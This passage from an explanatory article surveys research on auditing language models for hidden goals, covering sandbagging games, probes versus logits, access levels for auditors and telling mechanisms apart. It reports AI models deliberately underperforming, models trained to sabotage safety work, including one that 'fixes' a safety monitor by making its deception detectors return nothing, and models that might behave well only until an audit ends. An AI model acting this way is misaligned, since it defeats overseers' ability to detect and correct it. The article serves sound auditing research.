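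Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by leaning towards baking all the time. When they removed the shift, the models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text.

Developers of commercial models train them on far more varied examples. In the researchers' tests, broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no readable traces. Mixing an equal amount of web text into the narrow training also stopped the agents from reliably identifying even the broad subject. In one of the three models, though, the mixing also weakened the planted facts, which may explain part of the trace's disappearance.

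A goal that developed gradually over long and varied training would probably be harder to find than most planted ones, so the success rates on planted models, including some black-box results, are best read as optimistic estimates. For example, user sampling revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers because the models reproduced the kind of users that appeared in their training.

### Games with innocent models

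Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted habit, so an agent is never penalised for assuming that a model has one. Other auditing games include models without planted habits to measure false alarms.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a team could identify models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. One group prepared five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests, and the other three did not but had unusual behaviours that might arouse suspicion. The testing team first used black-box tests and linear probes. It wrongly classified all three normal models as sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbagging models, so it got only one of the five right. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

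Black-box tests did badly in this game. The probes did better and correctly flagged deception in one model, but they also flagged the odd habits of innocent models. When the team was allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

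Testers did much better when the models did not try to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two innocent ones. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who normally reviews Anthropic's audits had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly from their behaviour alone, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model.

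In one conversation, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model stopped the crashes by making the functions that detect deception return nothing.

On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three sabotaging models. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the overall report omitted it for the other two models, and their average scores were no worse than those of the models that did not sabotage. Averaging hid the evidence, just as exact-match scoring can discard nine correct digits out of ten. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

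This is a single game with five models, and Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. They point out that a model that recognises an audit might behave well until the audit ends.

### When a probe adds to the answer

A linear probe sometimes finds correct information in a model that gives wrong answers. The model may be concealing what it has worked out, but it may also simply be biased towards one answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe trained on other forms of argument could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

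Before it answers, the model gives a logit to "YES" and another to "NO", and it chooses the higher one. Suppose the gaps between the two logits are as follows:

| Conclusion | "YES" logit minus "NO" logit | Model's answer | Answer if the cut-off were 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 6.2 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 5.4 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 4.6 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 3.9 | YES | NO |

In this invented example, the gap separates valid from invalid conclusions perfectly. The answers are useless only because every gap is on the same side of zero. Qwen3-0.6B behaved similarly. The gap alone had an AUROC of 0.89, and moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, compared with 90% for the probe. The researchers chose each cut-off using other forms of argument, so they didn't fit it to the answers they were scoring.

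Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore available to anyone who could see the logits. A tester who could see only the text could recover about as much by putting four worked examples in the prompt, which raised accuracy to 82%. The examples shifted the gaps to centre on zero but left the order of the conclusions largely unchanged.

Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the probe with the logits whenever a model's answers are no better than guessing. If the gap between the logits separates right from wrong, the output is badly calibrated and the tester doesn't need white-box access. If only the probe separates them, the model has information that its answers don't reflect. If neither does, a linear probe adds nothing.

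They also tried a task in which an ant walks around a grid and the model judges a claim about where it ends up:

| Task | AUROC from the logits | AUROC from a probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic, model with 0.6 billion weights | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, model with 8 billion weights | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Ant's position after a short walk | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Ant's position after a long walk | 0.54 | 0.58 |

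On the logic task, the probe's advantage almost disappeared in the larger model. The probe found noticeably more than the logits on short walks, but there was hardly anything to find on long ones. When models wrote free answers instead of choosing between two words, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

The models in this study were small, and nobody had trained them to hide anything. Training a model to conceal information it has learned might keep that information out of its logits as well as its answers.

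### Information that a model does not use

The opposite mistake is to find information with a probe and conclude that the model uses it. Suppose a network stores three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and outputs *x* + *y*. A probe can read *z* perfectly, although *z* has no effect on the output. The taxi models were a less extreme case. Their activations contained the taxi's position, but the driving directions they generated implied an impossible map.

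A probe may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. In the logic task, valid conclusions tended to share more words with their premises than invalid ones did. A count of shared words had an AUROC of 0.76, so a probe could reach that score by detecting shared words alone. Villuri and colleagues therefore built some invalid conclusions from almost exactly the same words as the valid ones, and the probe still scored 0.90 on those.

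That result shows that the model contains the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change it and watch the output, so even a claim about a model's internals depends partly on its behaviour. In the small network, raising *z* by 1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising *x* by 1 raises the output by 1.

### How much access an audit needs

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues called for auditors to have white-box access. Provably, no feasible amount of black-box testing can detect a behaviour that depends on a sufficiently rare condition. Results from several of the planted models also support their position. Black-box tests failed on the sandbagging models, and Minder's agent learned far more from activation differences than from 50 questions.

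There is also a good case for behavioural evidence. Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors generally have only black-box access to unreleased models, so the alternative may be no outside audit. Behavioural tests also measure what a system does, which is what affects its users. A feature for deception in a model's activations is a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the model has deceived anyone. In Anthropic's game, the agent still had to talk to the model to confirm what the internal tool had suggested.

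The experiments suggest that outside auditors need more options than a chat window or full access to the weights. Several of the most useful methods need intermediate access, such as the ability to begin the model's answer, continue plain text, see logits or train a copy on a few examples. A company could offer all of these without handing over the weights. They wouldn't replace white-box access in every case, but they would allow much stronger tests than a chat window does.

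### Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

Even complete access to a model's internals might not be enough to show how it produced an output. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center asks whether there is always an efficient way to tell which of two mechanisms was responsible when both can produce the same output. For example, an AI model might predict that a camera will show smiling people because the people will be happy, or because someone will tamper with the camera.

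Its closest example of a hard case is a test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, one raises a smaller number *a* to the power *n* and divides the result by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. With *n* = 5 and *a* = 2, 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 2. With *n* = 6 and the same *a*, 2⁶ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 6 is not prime.

But 561 passes for every *a*, even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Prime numbers and numbers like 561 pass the test for different reasons, and the result doesn't show which reason applies.

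A stronger test can separate them. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 2¹⁴⁰, whose square is 2²⁸⁰, would have to leave 1 or 560, but it leaves 67. Mathematicians used the simpler test for many years before they found tests like this one, and the simpler test doesn't show how to construct a better one. Similarly, someone could have a model that predicts camera images very well but no practical way to find out which of its predictions depend on tampering.

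The post reports no known pair of clearly different mechanisms that still lacks an efficient way to tell them apart. Even so, the post's guess is that there is only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If the claim is false, a researcher with white-box access could read every weight and activation and still have no efficient way to recognise tampering.
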